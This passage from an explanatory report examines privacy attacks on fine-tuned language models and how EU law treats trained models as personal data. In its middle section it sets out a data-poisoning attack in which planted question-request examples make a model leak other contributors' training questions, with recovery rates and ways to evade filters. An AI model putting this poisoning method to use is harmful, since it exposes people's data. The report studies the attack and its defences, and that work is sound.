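Al Mamun and colleagues then trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the result. The models never stated the secret, however little noise the researchers added. But the researchers found that they could still look for it by submitting candidate numbers and measuring the model's loss on each. They scored every candidate against its neighbours, meaning numbers that differ from it by a digit or so:

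score = (average loss on neighbours − loss on candidate) / loss on candidate

Suppose Maria's PIN, 4821, has a loss of 6.2 after the noise, while its neighbours average 8.1, giving it a score of 0.31. The common PIN 1234 has a loss of 5.8 and its neighbours average 6.1, giving it a score of 0.05. The model is more likely to output 1234, but 4821 ranks first by score.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small with one invented nine-digit number, using the version of the attack that changes the training program. A lower validation loss means that the model predicts new text better. The fourth column gives the distance between the true number's score and the average for wrong candidates, in standard deviations:

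| Noise | ε | Validation loss | Distance from average | Rank of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that differential privacy, as developers currently use it, doesn't protect against their attack, but the table supports a much narrower claim. The true number ranked first only when ε was infinite, which means that training offered no privacy guarantee.

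At ε = 10, the true number scored below average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the wrong candidates scored higher, so a place in the top 100 would mean the list had only about 130 candidates. A below-average score would not help anyone search the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

The results don't contradict the formal guarantee, which covers anything an attacker can calculate from the finished model, including its losses. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds when the dataset is poisoned. Under the limit on reconstruction that Liu and colleagues cite, an attacker's chance of recovering a random nine-digit number at ε = 10 is at most about 1 in 45,000, ignoring the small δ. For a four-digit PIN, the limit is 69%. At ε = 100, the limit is practically 100% for both, so a successful attack would not have broken the guarantee even in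 that run.

The test also gave the attacker unusually broad access. Someone who controls the training program could turn off the noise. The ranking also requires the model's loss on text the attacker chooses, which many services don't reveal.

The experiment shows why developers might choose a weak privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the model's perplexity was exp(4.81) = 123, compared with about 2 at the lowest noise level. The model that predicted text well therefore had no formal protection. The loss in performance was much smaller for Szep and colleagues' hospital models.

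Feng and Tramèr measured leakage close to the formal limit set by ε when the base model had been tampered with. They challenge the reasoning of developers who accept a large ε because ordinary attacks recover much less than the limit allows, and they consider values of ε above 9 insecure when the base model comes from an untrusted source.

### Stealing questions from crowdsourced data

Attacks on secret numbers require the attacker to know something about the text around the secret. In September 2026, Furukawa and Oprea, who also developed COVA, published an attack that needs much less information. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes a company that fine-tunes a model on questions and answers collected from the public. The attacker is a contributor who wants to recover other people's questions. They know the general subject but not the base model, and they see only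 the text that the fine-tuned model produces.

The attacker contributes an ordinary question with its answer. They also contribute a second exchange, in which a user asks for a question on a particular topic and the assistant replies with the first question. Training on such exchanges teaches the model to answer requests for questions with ones from its training data. The model also does this with questions from other contributors and on topics that the poisoned examples don't cover.

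The researchers used public datasets to choose five topics for the poison, picking those whose questions most resembled questions on other topics. After training, they asked the model for questions on 416 mathematics and coding topics, collecting an average of 100 answers per topic. They gradually dropped topics that produced generic questions, which they recognised by how easily a separate small model could predict them.

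They tested four models on two public datasets, each with 5,040 benign examples. A question counted as recovered if some output matched it almost word for word, with a similarity score above 0.80 for the mathematics dataset and 0.75 for the mixed one. The table gives the percentage of questions recovered without poison and with 50 poisoned examples, about 1% of the data:

| Model | Mathematics | Mathematics and coding |
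|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.84 → 4.55 | 1.19 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.31 → 2.79 | 1.90 → 5.85 |
| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 1.85 → 3.15 | 1.21 → 5.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.38 → 8.84 | 1.84 → 2.28 |

The largest Qwen model revealed roughly 440 mathematics questions instead of 120. Recovery rose in seven of the eight cases, but some of the differences are too small to mean much. For Llama on mathematics with 100 poisoned examples, the paper reports 2.77% in one table and 3.18% in another.

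Before fine-tuning, the larger Qwen model matched only 0.04% of the mathematics questions, so it could hardly guess them from general knowledge. But the poison also trains a model to write questions in the style of the dataset, which might produce some matches by chance. A stricter test would check how often the outputs match similar questions that were left out of training.

An attacker can recover more by making more queries. With 100 poisoned examples and ten times as many queries, an attacker could extract 19.3% of the mathematics questions from the smaller Qwen model. A competitor could then submit the stolen questions to the company's model and train a copy on the answers. The researchers found that this worked well, but that questions from a poisoned model worked only slightly better than questions from a clean one.

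Some companies collect conversations with their own chatbot instead of accepting finished examples, so the attacker controls only the requests and the chatbot writes the replies. With 100 poisoned examples, this restriction reduced the larger Qwen model's recovery rate on mathematics from 8.44% to 3.49%, still above the 2.38% without poisoning.

### Filtering the contributions

The poison is hard to filter because it consists of sensible questions and correct-looking answers. The researchers tried three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example, on a mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 benign examples. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags):

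F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter scores 1. The best one had a precision of 0.369 and a recall of 0.388:

F1 = 2 × 0.369 × 0.388 / (0.369 + 0.388) = 0.378

After duplicates are removed, these figures mean catching 38 of 98 poisoned examples and wrongly flagging 65 benign ones. About 60 poisoned examples would remain, more than the 50 that were enough in the main test. The language-model judge caught only 4%.

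A company might do better with a simpler check, which is to search for repeated requests. The 100 poisoned examples contain only five different requests, each repeated 20 times with a different question as the reply. However, an attacker could reword the requests to avoid this check.

Changing how the company calculates the loss is more effective. In the main test, the loss covered both the questions and the answers. Calculating it only on the answers, as is standard, reduced recovery from 6.48% to 1.70% for the poisoned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and from 6.07% to 0.77% for the poisoned Llama model on the mixed dataset. In three of the four cases tested, poisoning still increased recovery slightly.

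The recovered questions were mathematics and coding problems, which often follow standard forms, and none contained private information about real people. In a test on general and financial questions, 100 poisoned examples increased recovery from the Llama and Mistral models but reduced it from both Qwen models. Personal messages must also be recovered more precisely than the similarity scores require, because an output could match most of a message from Maria Keller and still get her name, diagnosis or phone number wrong.

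## When a trained model counts as personal data under European law

If a stranger can recover Maria Keller's phone number from a model, European law may treat the model itself as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers training on her data either way. But if the finished model also contains personal data, every company that stores or runs it needs a legal basis for doing so, and Maria can ask for her details to be removed from it. If it doesn't, her rights cover only the training data and the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

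The main official guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote at the request of the Irish data protection authority. The EDPB exists to make authorities across Europe apply the GDPR consistently. National authorities should take "utmost account" of the opinion, but they still judge each model themselves.

### The test for an anonymous model

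The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. To decide whether information is anonymous, an authority considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the company or by anyone else. The EDPB applies this to models trained on personal data. Such a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
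- someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident

For a model to count as anonymous, the EDPB says the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be "insignificant", but gives no number. Authorities should consider the training data, how the developer releases the model, what other information people could obtain, the cost and time of obtaining it, and the technology available. A model on the open web needs stronger resistance to attempts to extract personal data than one that only a company's employees can use.

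The test is strict because it covers every person. A low average leak rate isn't enough if the model readily outputs a few people's details, as GPT-J and the Pythia models did with the most repeated Enron addresses.

Some models can't count as anonymous. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that person, and any model designed to answer questions about particular people using personal data from its training.

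### What the developer has to document

The developer has to show that its model is anonymous. The EDPB lists what an authority should ideally find in the developer's records:

- which sources the developer used, including web addresses, and how it limited or filtered personal data
- which training methods it chose to protect privacy, such as differential privacy
- who tested the model, when and how, and with what results
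- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not doing one
- advice from the company's data protection officer
- what it told customers about the remaining risks

The tests could cover membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training text. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists those attacks, so a developer who tested a model before Furukawa and Oprea published COVA would have good reason to test it again. Output filters also count for less than they might seem to, because the authority must consider people with direct access to the model.

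If the records don't let the authority confirm that the protections work, it can find that the developer has breached its duty of accountability, even if it hasn't found a leak. This is a heavy burden for developers who train on a web crawl, since they don't know whose details are in it.

### When the training was unlawful

Training on personal data needs a legal basis. One such basis, legitimate interest, doesn't require consent. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, have no less intrusive way to pursue it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it.

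If the developer had no valid legal basis, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate. The authority can consider that retraining might fix the problem.

The effect on later use depends mainly on whether personal data remains in the model:

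| Personal data remains in the model | Who uses the model | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | May make it unlawful, depending on the case |
| Yes | Another company | Depends partly on whether that company checked how the developer trained the model |
| No | Anyone | None |

A company that adopts someone else's model should check, for example, whether a court or authority has already ruled against the training. The bottom row gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, but the EDPB says claiming this isn't enough. A developer can still face penalties for the training itself, even if the model is truly anonymous.

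### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published earlier in 2024 by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models never store personal data, so keeping one on a server is not a matter for data protection law, and unlawful training doesn't affect the legality of using the model.

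Its best argument is that a model stores patterns among fragments of words, rather than names or other text. The name "Mia Müller" is split into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model's parameters record that "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" in some contexts. According to the Hamburg commissioner, this is a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated things like IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those points to a particular person or their property, which a fragment of a word doesn't do. A model also differs from an encrypted file, because no key will restore all the original text.

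This argument is weak because it looks at the fragments separately. A single digit contains no information about Maria Keller either, but if training makes the last four digits of her number far more likely whenever her name comes before them, the parameters together contain information about her. The EDPB states more generally that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) likewise conclude that a model that has memorised data about identifiable people remains subject to the GDPR after training.

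The Hamburg commissioner's second argument is harder to dismiss. The Court of Justice ignores ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise, and attackers usually need the training data to tell real details from invented ones. The $200 that Nasr and colleagues spent attacking ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the work of checking the output. Breaking through a model's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

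The EDPB's test also takes effort into account, so this argument could succeed for a particular model, but it can't establish that no model contains personal data. The effort required also varies a lot with the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants thousands of genuine phone numbers has to check them against something, but one who wants only Maria's can call the number and see who answers.

The disagreement continued after the EDPB's opinion. Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) held a public consultation, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025), which took comments until the end of August 2025.

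### Are models databases?

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a February 2026 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, disputes the comparison between models and databases. A database holds records that anyone with access can look up, while a model holds probabilities and usually composes new text. The brief argues that memorisation of personal information is unusual, mostly affects text that appears many times, and often takes contrived prompts to reveal. A correct-looking detail may also be a guess, as Luo and colleagues found for many email addresses. ICLE therefore wants the law to deal with harmful outputs. It says that if regulators treated every model as a store of personal records, developers would have to restrict useful systems to prevent a small risk.

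This is a reasonable case for how a law could work, and ICLE shows that much American law does. The US health privacy law, for instance, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and mainly restricts how they use and disclose patient information. It doesn't cover a general chatbot developer outside that group just because the developer's training data mentioned someone's illness.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) analyses American federal and Californian law, not the GDPR, and sets aside whether the training was legal. The GDPR regulates storage as well as disclosure, and it applies whether or not the data is in a database. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that models don't normally contain separate records. It asks only whether someone could reasonably extract personal data from the model. A model that rarely reveals personal data may still count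 as personal data, because the test applies to each person, not to an average across people.

The last four digits of a phone number aren't predictable, even if the area code is, so a model that repeatedly gets them right without a hint has very probably memorised them. ICLE also describes phone numbers as easy to reproduce because they are predictable text with few plausible continuations, but this doesn't hold for the last four digits.

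### A birth date that only some people can recover

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on conversations with its patients, including Maria Keller, and shares redacted copies of the conversations with researchers. The model gives her real birth date, 14 May 1978, to anyone who enters her redacted conversation, and a wrong date to anyone else.

The clinic could argue that the model is anonymous to nearly everyone. In a blog post, the law firm VISCHER (2024) describes the prompt as the key to identifying someone, and says that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. Here the key is the redacted conversation, which most people will never see.

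Under the EDPB's test, the model would probably still count as personal data. The authority has to consider extra information that particular people may have, and the clinic itself gave them the redacted copy. If 100 researchers have it, and each independently has a 1% chance of trying it on the model, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.63, or 63%

The missing name doesn't help the clinic much. If the conversation mentions Maria's postcode and her work as a vet, adding her exact birth date could be enough to single her out.

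Restricting the model to clinic staff would reduce the risk from outsiders. But the test also covers the clinic's own means of identifying Maria, and the clinic still has the original conversation. The clinic would have a better argument if the model gave the right date only occasionally, as in Furukawa and Oprea's experiments, where even 50 guesses with a redacted record rarely included it. The clinic would then have to show that the remaining chance was insignificant for Maria, not just for the average patient.

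Under Hamburg's approach, the model would contain no personal data, and the clinic's duties would begin when a birth date appeared in an answer. Maria could demand action on that answer but not on the model.

### Correcting and erasing what a model has learned

The GDPR gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and, in certain cases, to have data erased. Data protection authorities can also order an organisation to erase unlawfully processed data even if the people concerned haven't asked. The Court of Justice held this on 14 March 2024 in *Újpesti Polgármesteri Hivatal* (case C-46/23), which the EDPB cites. The case concerned a Budapest district council's data on residents who might qualify for pandemic aid.

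Unlike a council, which can comply by deleting entries from its files, a model's developer has no entry for Maria Keller to delete. Training on her forum post changed many parameters slightly, and the same parameters help the model write about other people and subjects. The Hamburg commissioner says that developers can't adjust individual parameters without risking damage to the whole model. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic strengthened one internal feature of Claude related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then kept talking about the bridge whatever users asked.

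That leaves developers with three imperfect remedies. They can filter the model's answers, which is quick but leaves the information in the parameters. They can try machine unlearning, which is further training intended to remove specific information from the model, but ICLE calls this technically immature and warns that it can fail or make the model worse. Or they can remove Maria's data and retrain from scratch, which is the most reliable option but very expensive for a large model, and doesn't change copies people have already downloaded.

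Correction is also difficult because a model can make up a false statement about someone, and deleting a training document won't fix an error that the model didn't memorise. In April 2024, the privacy group noyb objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI couldn't correct it. ICLE treats such errors as closer to defamation than to a data leak.

The EDPB doesn't require retraining in every case. When authorities choose a measure, they can consider the risk to the people affected, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They might therefore require only a filter if a huge model contains a single phone number, but thousands of patient records in a small model could justify deleting the model.

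### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's definition of personal data had not changed by December 2026, though the European Commission had proposed a narrower one in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under this proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify a person. That might have helped a developer who held no redacted records and could not get them.

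The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected the change. It announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports that this position keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament had not agreed its own position as of 22 October, and the two institutions cannot negotiate a final text until it does.

The Council's position also includes a proposed Article 88bis, which could matter more to developers. According to noyb, it would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data to train or run AI. The group's founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". The Council's text refers to people's existing right to object, though noyb says that right would apply anyway. The article would make it easier to train lawfully on personal data, but it would not make the resulting model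 anonymous.

### The AI Act's rule on data poisoning

The GDPR protects people whose data goes into a model, while the EU's AI Act also addresses attackers who tamper with that data. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have protection against cyberattacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or pretrained components, such as a poisoned dataset or a backdoored base model.

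The duty to guard against poisoning falls on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. It doesn't cover every chatbot. A company that builds a high-risk system for screening job applicants on someone else's language model has this duty even if it has never seen the model's training data. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra come under a separate chapter of the Act.

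The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
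| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Providers who follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, had come out. The others were still in development, so providers had no official standard on testing a model for poisoning.
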